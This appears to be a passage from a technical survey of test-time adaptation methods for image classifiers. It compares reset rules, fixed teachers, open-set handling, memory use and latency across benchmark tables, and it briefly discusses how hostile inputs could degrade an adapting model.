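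Lim and colleagues added ASR to ROID, a method that continually mixes the original weights into the adapted ones. On the hard streams, ROID scored 12.5% alone, 15.4% with fixed resets and 22.2% with ASR. On the easy ones, the three scored within 2 points of each other. ASR's settings had been chosen on a small part of one hard stream, which may have favoured ASR on the hard streams. A separate test repeated the four most damaging ImageNet-C corruptions 20 times. Between the first and last round, accuracy rose from 35.7% to 43.0% with ASR, but only from 35.6% to 35.8% with fixed resets, which erase whatever the model has learned.

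No reset rule is best for every network. St-Aubin and Shelhamer (2026), in *Dynamic Duos for Reliable Test-Time Adaptation*, compared several on ImageNet-C corruptions in five different orders. Their own rule resets a model when its predictions become less varied or less confident than before. The random rule resets just as often, but at arbitrary times:

| When the model resets | ViT-Base, Tent | ResNet-50, Tent | ViT-Base, ETA | ResNet-50, ETA |
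|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 45.1% | 38.4% | 52.4% | 44.2% |
| Every 1,000 steps | 43.8% | 42.0% | 56.5% | 46.6% |
| At random times | 44.5% | 39.6% | 55.8% | 46.3% |
| ASR's rule | 50.6% | 38.4% | 37.1% | 47.4% |
| Their own rule | 50.7% | 38.8% | 57.5% | 47.3% |

The transformer tends to collapse abruptly, which their rule detects. With Tent, the ResNet-50 deteriorates so gradually that the rule triggers late, and a fixed schedule works better. ASR's 37.1% reflects collapses in some of the five orders. St-Aubin and Shelhamer also ran the two networks together, giving more weight to whichever seemed more reliable, so that one could reset while the other kept working. With ETA, this reached 59.8% and used about 25% more forward computation than the transformer alone.

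Sójka, Masana and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation* that the averaged teacher only delays the accumulation of errors. After n steps, the original weights make up a share βⁿ of the teacher. With β = 0.999, this is 37% after 1,000 steps and less than 0.005% after 10,000. The rest comes from the student, including its mistakes, which the teacher passes back as pseudo-labels.

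Their remedy is to set β to 1, so that the teacher never changes. The student can still improve, because it learns to make consistent predictions for differently altered copies of an image. When they used only CoTTA's training loss on 20 repetitions of ImageNet-C, accuracy was 7.9% with the averaged teacher and 31.3% with the fixed one. The fixed teacher also kept the negative flip rate steady.

However, a fixed teacher limits how far the student can adapt. The complete CoTTA method reached 52.8% on the same repeated stream with its averaged teacher and only 35.4% with a fixed one. With batches of 10 images instead of 64, the result reversed, to 3.8% and 27.6%. Sójka and colleagues averaged accuracy over five long tests, which included paintings and drawings as well as corrupted photographs:

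| Method | Batches of 64 | Batches of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen model | 36.4% | 36.4% |
| Recomputed statistics only | 46.4% | 42.1% |
| Tent | 17.4% | 14.5% |
| CoTTA | 42.7% | 16.9% |
| RoTTA | 38.1% | 39.3% |
| PeTTA | 46.6% | 46.3% |
| SAR | 49.6% | 44.1% |
| EATA | 50.5% | 47.6% |
| AdaContrast with a fixed teacher | 50.4% | 48.8% |
| RDumb | 53.3% | 46.2% |

PeTTA, designed for persistent adaptation, combines a balanced buffer, stored source statistics and a teacher model that updates at a varying rate. AdaContrast trains the network to give similar features to altered copies of the same image. Three years after its publication, RDumb still had the highest average with batches of 64. Recomputing the statistics for each batch, with nothing carried over, also did better than CoTTA and RoTTA at both batch sizes.

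Changing the loss does not remove the need for such safeguards. COME, the more cautious form of entropy minimisation, prevented collapse in Zhang and colleagues' tests. But when Lim and colleagues added it to ETA on the long, easy streams, accuracy fell from 43.2% to 6.3%.

### Different shifts in the same batch

A server may receive foggy, noisy and clear images at the same time, and a single set of weight updates has to be a compromise between them. Fan and colleagues used Tent to adapt a ViT-Base separately to each ImageNet-C corruption, then compared the resulting weight changes. The average cosine similarity between the changes was 0.69, and those for one corruption were almost unrelated to those for some of the others.

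MoETTA gives each normalisation layer several alternative sets of scales and offsets, nine in the best configuration. A small added network, the router, selects one set for each image and learns during use. A second loss keeps the router from sending every image to the same set. With all 15 corruptions mixed, accuracy was 55.5% for the frozen model, 63.2% with Tent, 64.3% with EATA and 67.2% with MoETTA. Without the second loss, MoETTA's accuracy fell to 26.3%. The full method took about 2.5 times as long as the frozen model, only slightly longer than EATA.

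Fan and colleagues then added sketches, artistic renditions, difficult natural photographs and unaltered ImageNet images to the mixture. MoETTA reached 66.2% accuracy, compared with 55.9% for the frozen model and 62.3% for Tent. Tent still helped in both mixtures, so mixed shifts reduced the benefit of adaptation but did not cause collapse. This result may depend on the architecture, because a ViT's layer normalisation does not combine statistics from different images.

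### Inputs that belong to no known class

Adaptation can make a model worse at noticing unfamiliar objects even as it classifies familiar ones more accurately. Li and Shelhamer (2026), in *A Closer Look at In-Distribution vs. Out-of-Distribution Accuracy*, mixed CIFAR-10-C with an equal number of corrupted house numbers, which belong to none of its ten classes. Tent raised accuracy on the known classes from 81.7% to 85.3%. But the probability that the model was more confident about a random known image than a random unknown one fell from 77.9% to 70.0%.

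UniEnt lowers entropy for images that seem familiar and raises it for those that do not. It increased this probability to 87.2%, with 84.6% accuracy on the known classes. But rejecting unfamiliar images meant rejecting some known ones too. At the threshold with the best balance, UniEnt rejected 89.5% of the unknown images but accepted and correctly classified only 65.2% of the known ones. For Tent, the figures were 59.8% and 70.2%.

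Replacing softmax with a sigmoid also helped. A sigmoid scores each class independently, so all the scores can be low. With sigmoid outputs, Tent gave known images higher confidence than unknown ones 83.0% of the time and lost only 0.2 points of accuracy. This change required retraining the last layer on source data.

Results were much worse on ImageNet-C. Li and Shelhamer mixed in images of objects outside the 1,000 classes and ran ResNet-50 through the corruptions without resets. The table gives accuracy on the known classes:

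| Method | 25% unknown | 50% unknown | 75% unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen model | 18.2% | 18.2% | 18.2% |
| Tent | 7.2% | 5.6% | 4.0% |
| SAR | 29.6% | 26.3% | 18.4% |
| UniEnt | 36.7% | 35.5% | 32.4% |
| OSTTA | 40.1% | 38.3% | 35.0% |

Tent's accuracy was only 9.6% even without unknown images, so they were not its main problem. OSTTA, which ignores an image if the model becomes less confident about it after an update, stayed well above the frozen model's accuracy. But neither OSTTA nor UniEnt could separate known from unknown images much better than chance. SAR did better with a ViT-Base, which gave known images higher confidence than unknown ones about 69% of the time.

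Unknown inputs are not always harmful. In *Learning from Unknown for Open-Set Test-Time Adaptation*, Rafi, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) argue that methods should learn from them instead of discarding them. Li and Shelhamer found one case that supports this. UniEnt's accuracy on CIFAR-10-C was 83.8% without unknown images and 85.6% when half the images came from CIFAR-100-C, whose objects look similar. It was 84.6% when the unknown images were house numbers instead.

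### Hostile inputs

When a frozen model classifies each input separately, one user's inputs don't affect another user's predictions. But if a model adapts by recomputing its normalisation statistics from each batch, the images in that batch affect one another's predictions. If it also keeps its weight updates, one user's images can affect the predictions for everyone who uses the model later. Someone could therefore poison the model without access to its training data or its weights.

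The one-dimensional recentring example shows how large such an effect could be. Suppose that nothing has shifted, but an attacker supplies a tenth of the inputs in a very large batch, all with the value 10. These raise the batch average from 0 to 1, and the threshold with it. The error rate on the other inputs then rises from 2.3% to 8.0%. This calculation uses a deliberately simple model. None of the experiments described above included a deliberate attacker, so they cannot show how much damage one could do to a real network or how well the safeguards would limit it.

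The safeguards also have gaps against hostile inputs. An entropy filter removes only inputs the model is uncertain about, so a confidently misclassified input passes through. A buffer may reuse a hostile image in many updates. Anchoring limits how far important weights can move, but does not protect the statistics of the current batch. RDumb erases all damage to the weights within 64,000 images, though the attacker can then start again. Keeping a separate adapted model for each user would confine the damage to the attacker's own model, but would require storing more weights. MEMO also prevents one user's inputs from affecting another's predictions, because it restores the original weights after every image.

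## Memory: activations, copies and stored examples

Giving each user a separate adapted model can contain the damage from hostile inputs, and it takes little storage if the models differ only in their normalisation layers. Updating a model takes more memory, but only temporarily. Marsden, Döbler and Yang (2023) measured a peak of 6.36 GB on a graphics processor (GPU) when Tent adapted a ViT-Base in batches of 64 images (*Universal Test-time Adaptation through Weight Ensembling, Diversity Weighting, and Prior Correction*). An iPhone 13 has 4 GB in total, according to Song, Lee and colleagues (2023) in *EcoTTA*.

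### What takes up the memory

The table gives typical sizes for a ViT-Base, which has 86 million weights of 4 bytes each:

| Part | Size | How long it stays in memory |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 344 MB | Always |
| Activations for the backward pass | About 6 GB with Tent and 64 images | Until the backward pass has used them |
| Gradients | 0.15 MB with Tent, 344 MB if all weights change | Until the update |
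| Optimiser state | Up to twice the size of the gradients | From one update to the next |
| Extra copies of the model | 344 MB each | As long as the method runs |
| Stored images | 0.15 MB each | As long as the method runs |

The optimiser is the rule that turns gradients into weight changes. Plain gradient descent stores no extra values between steps. Momentum keeps one running average for each updated weight, and Adam keeps two.

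Peak working memory is the most memory a device needs at any one moment, and activations usually take up most of it. Lasting storage stays occupied between inputs. A device with less memory than this peak cannot make the update, even if most of the space would be free a moment later.

A frozen model also produces activations, but it can discard each layer's input as soon as that layer has finished. Its peak therefore depends on its largest layers and not on the sum of all layers. An adapting model has to keep activations from many layers at once. Hu, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *FoCTTA*, estimate its memory as

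M = Σ [m(θₗ) + B · m(aₗ)]

where m(θₗ) is the size of the weights in layer l, m(aₗ) is the size of the activations that one image produces there, and B is the batch size. Marsden and colleagues' measurements fit this formula well. Tent needed 6.36 GB with 64 images in memory and 0.44 GB with one, so each additional image took about 94 MB. Subtracting one image from the smaller figure leaves 346 MB, almost exactly the size of the weights.

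### Why updating few weights saves little

Tent changes only 0.21% of the weights in a ResNet-50. This makes the gradients and the optimiser state tiny, but it has much less effect on the activations. A linear layer with input a, weights W and offset b computes a′ = aW + b. In the backward pass it receives the gradient of the loss with respect to its output, g = ∂L/∂a′, and can compute two further gradients from it:

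∂L/∂a = gWᵀ, ∂L/∂W = aᵀg

The gradient with respect to a linear layer's input is passed to the preceding layer, and computing it requires only the weights W. The gradient with respect to W is needed only if W will be updated, and computing it requires the input a, which the device must have kept since the forward pass. A linear layer can therefore discard its input only if its weights are frozen.

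In a normalisation layer with output γz + β, the corresponding gradients for one channel are

∂L/∂γ = Σ gz, ∂L/∂β = Σ g

where the sums run over every image and position. The scale γ is a single number, but its gradient depends on every normalised value z in the channel. Updating only the offset β would not solve the problem. Tent calculates the mean and standard deviation from the current batch, and the gradient that passes back through this calculation also depends on z.

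One feature map in ResNet-50 shows how unequal the sizes are. It has 256 channels of 56 × 56 values. For 64 images in 32-bit numbers it takes

64 × 256 × 56 × 56 × 4 bytes ≈ 206 MB

One normalisation layer in ResNet-50 has 256 channels, so its scale and offset take 256 × 2 × 4 bytes, or 2 KB. To update them, the device has to hold about 100,000 times as much feature-map data. The network has 53 normalisation layers, though many have smaller feature maps.

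Ma, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *SURGEON*, measured activation memory on a WideResNet-28 with batches of 200 small images. Updating every weight required 3,697 MB. Tent required 1,762 MB, only about half less, even though it leaves over 99% of the weights fixed. This is probably because such networks alternate convolutions with normalisation layers whose inputs are about equally large, and Tent can discard the inputs to the convolutions but has to keep the inputs to the normalisation layers.

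Skipping uncertain images does little to reduce memory use. EATA leaves some images out of its loss, but Song and colleagues point out that the usual software still calculates gradients for the full batch. EATA used as much memory as Tent in their tests.

### One image at a time

The simplest way to save memory is to keep fewer images in it at once. With gradient accumulation, the device runs the forward and backward pass for one image, adds the gradient to a running total, and discards the activations. After 64 images, it updates the weights once, using the same average gradient as a batch of 64.

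Marsden and colleagues tested this on ImageNet-R, a collection of paintings, cartoons and other renditions. Tent's memory use fell from 6.36 GB to 0.44 GB, and its error stayed at 53.3%. The memory use of ROID, their own method, fell from 10.90 GB to 0.69 GB, and its error went from 44.2% to 44.1%. ROID uses more memory than Tent partly because it also passes altered copies of the images through the network.

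The results match because a ViT has no batch statistics. In a network with batch normalisation, accumulating gradients does not compensate for computing each mean and standard deviation from only a few images. Song and colleagues ran Tent on a small convolutional network whose error on CIFAR-100-C was 69.7% without adaptation. Tent reduced the error to 40.9% with batches of 16, but increased it to 82.2% with batches of two and 99.0% with single images. Mixing in the source statistics reduced these errors to 38.2%, 47.7% and 52.2%. Single-image adaptation then beat the frozen model, but its improvement was more than a third smaller than with batches of 16.

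Hu and colleagues found a similar limit on a 36.5 MB network, where Tent became more accurate than the frozen model only when the batch was large enough to use about eight times that much memory.

### Keeping fewer activations

Other methods keep the batch and reduce what each layer stores. EcoTTA freezes the original network, divides it into four or five parts, and attaches a small trainable network to each. Each small network has one normalisation layer and one convolution block, and only these added layers have to store their inputs. A penalty keeps each small network's output close to that of the frozen part beside it. This limits how far the model drifts without requiring a second copy, because the original network is still there.

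With a ResNet-50 and batches of 32, Song and colleagues counted the following memory for weights and activations together:

| Method | Memory | Error on ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen model | 91 MB | 82.4% |
| Tent | 1,486 MB | 66.2% |
| CoTTA | 3,132 MB | 62.6% |
| EcoTTA, four parts | 438 MB | 64.6% |
| EcoTTA, five parts | 747 MB | 63.4% |

EcoTTA was more accurate than Tent and used 50 to 70% less memory, but the developer has to train its added networks on source data before release. For ImageNet, this took three passes over the training set. A small part of the data may be enough, since EcoTTA's error on CIFAR-10-C was 12.1% when the networks were trained on the full training set and 12.9% when they were trained on a tenth of it.

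SURGEON needs no preparation. It keeps the complete activations during the forward pass, so the current predictions do not change, but it stores only some of the values for the backward pass. The resulting weight gradients are approximate. For each batch it does the following:

1. Run a forward and backward pass on a small sample of the batch.
2. Measure the typical size of the gradients in each layer, which serves as an estimate of how much the layer can contribute to adaptation.
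3. Calculate −log(mₗ/Σm) for each layer, where mₗ is the size of its activations. Layers with small activations score higher.
4. Scale both measures to a maximum of one and multiply them to get the layer's importance Iₗ.
5. Discard a share 1 − Iₗ/max(I) of each layer's stored activations, then adapt on the full batch.

A layer that is a quarter as important as the most important layer keeps a quarter of its values. The device stores one extra bit for each original value to record whether it was kept. With 32-bit numbers, the average storage per original value falls from 32 bits to 0.25 × 32 + 1 = 9 bits.

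MECTA, as Ma and colleagues describe it, saves memory by adapting on fewer images, channels and layers at a time. It uses the batch-normalisation statistics to decide which layers to update, so it has little to work with in a transformer. Ma and colleagues compared these methods on ImageNet-C with batches of 64 and a ResNet-50 that its developers had already trained for robustness. Their memory figures include only activations:

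| Method | Activation memory | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen model | 196 MB | 74.4% |
| Recomputed statistics only | 196 MB | 60.5% |
| Tent | 2,714 MB | 55.2% |
| CoTTA | 5,317 MB | 54.4% |
| EcoTTA | 1,503 MB | 54.2% |
| SURGEON, all layers | 1,125 MB | 55.5% |
| SURGEON, normalisation layers only | 912 MB | 55.2% |
| MECTA | 651 MB | 70.1% |

The frozen model's 196 MB equals the 206 MB feature map in the earlier example. The figures differ because computers often count a megabyte as 1,048,576 bytes instead of 1,000,000.

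Recomputing the batch normalisation statistics, which needs no gradients, achieved almost three quarters of Tent's improvement without any additional activation memory. The remaining 5.3 points required about 2.5 GB with Tent and about 0.7 GB with the smaller version of SURGEON. Recomputing the statistics is therefore the first thing to try on a device with little memory if the network uses batch normalisation.

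MECTA used the least memory of the methods that change weights, but here it did worse than recomputing the statistics alone, which was not a general result. Ma and colleagues also ran the methods on a Jetson Xavier NX, a small computer for robots and cameras, with batches of eight images from CIFAR-100-C. MECTA had an error of 38.2% with 22.8 MB of activations, close to SURGEON's 37.8% with 22.4 MB. Tent had an error of 41.9% with 109 MB.

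The same test included gradient checkpointing, an older technique from ordinary training. The device keeps only the activations between blocks of layers and recalculates the rest during the backward pass. This keeps the gradients exact but requires extra computation. Checkpointing used 62.1 MB, nearly three times as much as SURGEON. Its error was 45.2%, slightly higher than the 44.0% from recomputed statistics alone, so exact gradients of a label-free loss did not guarantee a better model.

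FoCTTA uses smaller batches and updates fewer layers. Before release, the developer alters the training images to imitate a shift and records which layers receive the largest gradients. After release, the system updates only those layers. FoCTTA selects from the feature-extracting layers rather than the normalisation layers, which makes it less sensitive to small batches. When Hu and colleagues instead ranked layers by the size of their weights, the adapted model was less accurate than the unadapted one. Like EcoTTA, FoCTTA requires source data before release.

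### Adapting without a backward pass

Forward-only methods do not store activations. *FOZO* estimates gradients from small random changes, a form of zeroth-order optimisation. Such estimates are noisy, and the noise grows with the number of weights. *Curvature-Aware Zeroth-Order Optimization for Memory-Efficient Test-Time Adaptation* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2026) introduced CAZO, which reduces the noise by choosing the size of the random changes separately for each weight.

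CAZO freezes the original network and adapts only a small module inserted into the third of the ViT's 12 layers. For each weight in this module it keeps a running average of the squared gradient estimates:

D ← (1 − ν)D + νg²

CAZO then draws the random change for that weight from a normal distribution with variance 1/D. If one weight's gradient estimates are typically twice as large as another's, its random changes are half as large. CAZO thus tests smaller changes to the weights that affect the loss more. The running averages add only one number per adapted weight.

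The researchers measured GPU memory for a ViT-Base with batches of 64 on an NVIDIA H20, a data-centre GPU:

| Method | Backward pass | GPU memory | Accuracy on ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen model | No | 1,543 MB | 55.5% |
| FOA | No | 1,553 MB | 65.8% |
| CAZO | No | 1,695 MB | 69.0% |
| T3A | No | 1,853 MB | 56.9% |
| Tent | Yes | 6,404 MB | 59.8% |
| EATA | Yes | 6,696 MB | 66.8% |
| RoTTA | Yes | 9,126 MB | 56.3% |
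| CoTTA | Yes | 17,773 MB | 61.9% |

CAZO needed about 10% more memory than the frozen model, while Tent needed more than four times as much. Tent's figure is very close to the 6.36 GB that Marsden and colleagues measured, which suggests the two groups measured nearly the same thing.

CAZO is slow because it runs 40 forward passes per image. The passes run one after another and reuse the same memory. With only four passes, CAZO used practically the same memory (1,693 MB) and reached 65.2% accuracy. Ordinary zeroth-order optimisation with 40 passes used the same memory as CAZO and reached 62.9%, so CAZO's separate step sizes raised accuracy by about six points.

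Forward-only methods can also work on models with rounded weights. Storing each weight in 8 bits instead of 32 shrinks a ViT-Base from 344 MB to about 86 MB. CAZO raised accuracy from 54.1% to 67.8% for an 8-bit version and from 47.6% to 61.2% for a 6-bit version.

ELaTTA uses even less working memory, because its search involves only the final features, which are 768 numbers for a ViT-Base. Luo and colleagues measured a peak of 696 MB for single images, compared with 702 MB for FOA, 767 MB for CAZO and 1,130 MB for CoTTA.

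MEMO also adapts to a single image, but it needed 8,632 MB in the same comparison because it processes a batch of altered copies of the image and changes all the weights. Processing one input at a time therefore saves memory only if the method does not turn that input into a large batch.

Memory figures from different papers can give a misleading ranking. Tent's 0.44 GB with single images is lower than ELaTTA's 696 MB, even though Tent has to store activations and ELaTTA does not. Marsden and colleagues report the memory the software had allocated on the GPU, while a different set-up may also count other buffers and libraries. To tell which method needs less memory, both must be measured on the same machine in the same way.

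### Why a Raspberry Pi shows such a small increase

The benchmark *BoTTA* (2025), which tests adaptation on small devices, seems to contradict all this. In its tests on a Raspberry Pi, a cheap single-board computer, peak memory with adaptation was only 1.05 to 1.08 times the peak without it. This is most probably because the measurement covers the whole running program, which uses a large fixed amount of memory that makes the relative increase look small.

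Luo and colleagues' own test on a Raspberry Pi 5 shows how large this fixed amount can be. They measured the peak memory of the whole process, including the Python program and the PyTorch library as well as the model. Without adaptation, the peak was 1,081 MB, of which the ViT-Base weights took up only about 330 MB. With ELaTTA, it was 1,109 MB, 1.03 times as much.

A method with a backward pass can also produce a small ratio. In the Jetson test, Tent stored 109 MB of activations, almost 14 times the 8 MB stored when the system only recomputed the statistics. Adding that 101 MB difference to a program that already occupies 1,081 MB would increase the total by only 9%, slightly more than the increase in *BoTTA*.

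The peak can also come from something other than adaptation. If a program briefly holds two copies of the weights while loading them, a later update raises the recorded peak only if it needs more memory than loading did. Ma and colleagues saw a related effect on Segformer-B5, a transformer that labels every pixel of a street scene. SURGEON's peak activation memory was 380 MB, the same as the frozen model's, because the forward pass alone required more memory than the stored activations.

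Small ratios like these depend on small batches, small images or small models. On the H20, Tent needed about 4.9 GB more than the frozen ViT-Base for 64 images. Adding that to a 1,081 MB program would multiply its memory by 5.5, too much for a device with 4 GB. The peak memory of the whole program determines whether it fits on a device. Activation counts are more useful for comparing methods, because they exclude the software library, whose size can mask the differences.

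### Storage that lasts between inputs

Corrections to features need very little lasting storage. NEO's running mean for a ViT-Base takes 3 KB, and ELaTTA's 16 directions take 0.05 MB, about 0.015% of the model's size. EATA's anchoring needs two extra numbers for each adapted weight, or about 0.3 MB if it adapts only the normalisation layers of a ViT-Base.

Caches of examples can be larger, depending on what they contain. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels takes 150 KB at one byte per colour value, so a buffer of 64 images, like RoTTA's, takes about 10 MB. Storing the same images as 32-bit numbers, ready for the network, takes four times as much. A feature vector of 512 32-bit numbers takes only 2 KB, but a method that stores 16 vectors for each of 1,000 classes needs about 33 MB. This is still only a tenth of the size of a ViT-Base, and much less than the activations for a single batch.

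CoTTA keeps three copies of the network (a student, a teacher and the original weights), which together take about 1 GB for a ViT-Base. Sójka and colleagues propose a teacher that never changes, which can also serve as the original and so saves 344 MB. But the copies are only a small part of CoTTA's peak memory of 17.8 GB. Most of the rest is taken up by the activations of a network in which every weight can change.

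When a model is adapted separately for each user or site, only the parts that differ need separate copies. The scales and offsets of a ResNet-50 take about 0.2 MB, and separate normalisation statistics take about another 0.2 MB. A hospital group with 50 scanners could store both for every scanner in about 20 MB, while 50 complete copies of the network would take 5 GB. A service with a million users would need about 400 GB for the separate parts, or 100 TB for complete copies. Any optimiser state kept between updates adds to these figures. Peak working memory does not grow with the number of users if the server adapts for one user at a time.

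## Compute: whether the gain survives the time it takes

Most of the accuracy figures so far come from tests that hold back the next batch until the model has finished adapting to the last one. A camera keeps producing images while the model adapts. An accurate but slow method may miss images, answer late or drain a battery, and any of these can cancel its gain.

### Latency, throughput and overhead

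Latency is the time between an input's arrival and the model's prediction. Throughput is the number of inputs a system processes per second. Total overhead is the extra time that adaptation adds over a period of use.

Adaptation can affect these quantities very differently, because some of its work comes before the prediction and some after. Recomputed normalisation statistics have to be ready before the model can predict. Tent's backward pass normally runs after the prediction, so it does not delay the current answer, but it must finish before the model can start on the next batch.

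Sreeram and colleagues measured both parts for nine methods. They used a ResNet-50 with batches of 64 images on an NVIDIA RTX 4080, a graphics card for desktop computers. SHOT-IM is SHOT without the clustered pseudo-labels. DeYO and CMF add further checks on which images to learn from, and CMF also pulls the weights back towards their original values. The last column gives accuracy on ImageNet-C at the highest severity when the stream waits:

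| Method | Until the prediction | After the prediction | Total per batch | Accuracy, no time limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen model | 38.7 ms | 0 | 38.7 ms | 18.2% |
| NEO | 38.7 ms | 0 | 38.8 ms | 22.1% |
| LAME | 40.2 ms | 0 | 40.3 ms | 17.4% |
| Recomputed statistics | 41.0 ms | 0 | 41.1 ms | 31.7% |
| Tent | 41.1 ms | 56.1 ms | 97.1 ms | 42.9% |
| ETA | 41.1 ms | 56.6 ms | 97.7 ms | 48.4% |
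| SHOT-IM | 41.1 ms | 79.8 ms | 121.0 ms | 42.4% |
| DeYO | 41.1 ms | 88.6 ms | 129.7 ms | 48.8% |
| CMF | 41.1 ms | 119.0 ms | 160.1 ms | 49.1% |
| SAR | 41.1 ms | 154.1 ms | 195.2 ms | 44.1% |

If a single batch arrives at an idle system, Tent delays the predictions for that batch by only 2.4 ms. In continuous use, however, Tent cuts throughput from 1,654 images per second to 659. Processing the 781 batches of one corruption takes 76 seconds with Tent, compared with 30 seconds for the frozen model. If the processor draws roughly constant power, Tent also uses about 2.5 times as much energy.

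ETA learns from fewer images than Tent but is no faster, for the same reason that it saves no memory.

### A stream that does not wait

Alfarra and colleagues tested methods on a stream that delivers batches as fast as the frozen model can process them. If r is the number of batches that arrive per second and R the number that the method can process, the method adapts to one batch in every

C = ⌈r/R⌉

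where the brackets mean rounding up. A method that is 2.4 times as slow as the stream has C = 3 and adapts to every third batch. While it is busy, a second copy of the most recently adapted model predicts the other batches without learning from them. A slow method therefore still answers every input, but it learns from fewer of them.

The table shows the average error of a ResNet-50 on ImageNet-C, with the model reset before each corruption. DDA is the image-repair method from *Back to the Source*.

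| Method | C | Error if the stream waits | Error if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen model | 1 | 82.0% | 82.0% |
| Recomputed statistics, mixed with source values | 1 | 66.7% | 66.7% |
| EATA | 3 | 52.0% | 55.6% |
| SHOT | 3 | 59.9% | 59.1% |
| Tent | 3 | 57.3% | 61.6% |
| SAR | 8 | 56.2% | 63.4% |
| MEMO | 54 | 76.3% | 81.9% |
| CoTTA | 103 | 61.5% | 68.0% |
| DDA | 810 | 64.4% | 82.0% |

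If the data stream pauses while each method adapts, SAR (2023) beats SHOT (2020) by 3.7 percentage points. If the stream keeps running, SAR falls 4.3 points behind SHOT. Recomputing the normalization statistics loses no accuracy when the stream keeps running, and it overtakes CoTTA and DDA. DDA does no better than the frozen model because repairing one batch takes as long as the stream takes to deliver 810, and each corruption supplies only about 780.

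The ranking of methods also depends on how fast the data arrives. SAR had lower error than Tent when batches arrived at an eighth of the frozen model's processing speed or slower, but higher error at a quarter of that speed or faster. EATA had the lowest error at every speed tested.

Elaborate methods can keep their lead on the fast stream. On a vision transformer, SAR's error rose from 43.8% to 54.5% and Tent's from 55.0% to 61.1%, which left SAR 6.6 points ahead. A higher learning rate can also make up for fewer updates. On four of the corruptions, Tent had an error of 56.4% with a learning rate of 0.0001 and unlimited time, and 55.9% on the fast stream with four times that learning rate.

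The values of C apply to one set-up and can change greatly in another. CoTTA took about 100 times as long as the frozen model here, but only eight times as long in the *MoETTA* measurements. The difference is probably due to the number of altered copies of each image that it processed.

### Missing predictions as well as updates

The second copy of the model needs memory and a processor of its own, which a small device may not have. In *Tempora*, a single model does everything, and a batch that it misses gets no prediction. Batches arrive every 39.9 ms, slightly more than the frozen model needs, and a buffer holds the latest batch while the model is busy. The score is

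(batches served / batches that arrived) × accuracy on the batches served

ETA correctly classifies 45.6% of the images in the batches it serves, but it serves only 41% of the batches, so it scores 0.41 × 45.6% = 18.7%. The frozen model serves every batch and scores 18.2%. To match that score, a method that serves 41% of the batches must classify more than 44% of their images correctly. ETA is slightly above this threshold, and Tent, at 40.3%, is below it. Recomputing the statistics is less accurate than either, at 31.7%, but it serves 97.2% of the batches and scores 30.8%.

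More time between batches changes the order:

| Method | Every 39.9 ms | Every 79.8 ms | Every 159.6 ms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen model | 18.2% | 18.2% | 18.2% |
| Recomputed statistics | 30.8% | 31.7% | 31.7% |
| Tent | 16.6% | 34.9% | 42.9% |
| ETA | 18.7% | 39.2% | 48.4% |
| CMF | 11.5% | 23.9% | 48.9% |
| SAR | 7.8% | 16.6% | 35.5% |

An operator can make up for this extra time by adding graphics cards. If each camera sends 30 images per second, one card could serve about 55 cameras with the frozen model, 51 with recomputed statistics or 21 with ETA. Moving from recomputed statistics to ETA would raise accuracy from 32% to 48% but require about 2.4 times as many cards.

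What happens to inputs that arrive while a model is adapting matters as much as the speed of the method. On Alfarra and colleagues' fast stream, where a second copy of the model answers while the first adapts, ETA classified 44.4% of all images correctly. With a single model on a similarly fast stream, it classified 18.7% correctly.

Even the presence of a buffer can change how the methods rank. Recomputing the statistics takes 41.1 ms per batch, 1.2 ms longer than the interval between batches. Without a buffer, the model is still processing the first batch when the second arrives, so it misses the second and is idle until the third. It processes only 50.1% of the batches and scores 15.9%, less than the frozen model. A buffer nearly doubles this score but raises the average response time from 41.0 to 60.8 ms because batches have to wait.

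### Late answers and limited budgets

In many applications a late answer is worth less but not worthless. Sreeram and colleagues model a user who submits the next batch as soon as the previous answers appear, for example while a phone tags a large collection of photographs. They multiply the accuracy on each batch by

1 / (1 + d/(T − λ))

where λ is the frozen model's 39.9 ms, d is the delay beyond λ, and T is the response time at which a correct answer loses half its value.

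With Tent, this user waits 56.1 ms for the previous update to finish and 41.1 ms for the new predictions, so the delay d is 97.2 − 39.9 = 57.3 ms. If T is 50 ms, each correct answer keeps 1/(1 + 57.3/10.1), or about 15%, of its value. Tent's accuracy of 42.9% becomes a score of 6.5%, compared with 28.4% for recomputed statistics. For a more patient user with a T of 200 ms, ETA scores 35.5% and recomputed statistics 31.5%.

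These scores apply to a user who always has the next batch ready. A user who paused for 60 ms between requests would hardly notice Tent's delay, because the update would finish during the pause.

The third kind of pressure is a limit on total overhead. A drone that inspects crops, for example, may tolerate a slow answer but has only one battery charge. In this test, the model adapts until it has used up its budget, and the weights then stay as they are. The frozen model needs about 31 seconds for each corruption, and the table shows accuracy for different amounts of additional time:

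| Method | 1 s | 4 s | 8 s | 32 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recomputed statistics | 31.7% | 31.7% | 31.7% | 31.7% |
| SHOT-IM | 32.2% | 37.2% | 40.5% | 42.8% |
| Tent | 0.8% | 24.1% | 40.6% | 43.1% |
| ETA | 0.9% | 29.2% | 46.9% | 48.6% |
| SAR | 0.4% | 1.3% | 36.6% | 42.3% |

With a time limit of one second, Tent, ETA and SAR stop adapting after 7 to 18 batches. After that, they classify 0.1% of the images correctly, the same as random guessing among 1,000 classes.

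The main cause is the normalisation statistics. These methods discard the stored source values, but the network needs stored values again once adaptation stops. The evaluation used running averages that the layers had collected since adaptation began, and these were still far from the right values after so few batches.

SHOT-IM avoided this because it keeps the source statistics. Sreeram and colleagues confirmed this by swapping the two methods' treatments. On impulse noise, ETA's accuracy rose from 0.5% to 22.7% when it kept the source statistics, while SHOT-IM's fell from 19.8% to 0.5% when it discarded them and updated only the normalisation layers.

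A system could therefore avoid this collapse by stopping the gradient steps but continuing to recompute the statistics, which adds about 1.2 ms per batch, or just under a second for a whole corruption. Many published implementations keep recomputing the statistics by accident, because they delete the stored values and never restore them.

### How far the rankings carry over

The main experiment combined 16 time limits with 15 corruptions, giving 240 comparisons. CMF was the most accurate method on ten of the 15 corruptions without time limits, but in only 29 of the 240 comparisons with them, and it was less accurate than the frozen model in 79. ETA was the most accurate in 103, although it was never the best without a limit. NEO, which adds almost no time, was the only method that was never less accurate than the frozen model.

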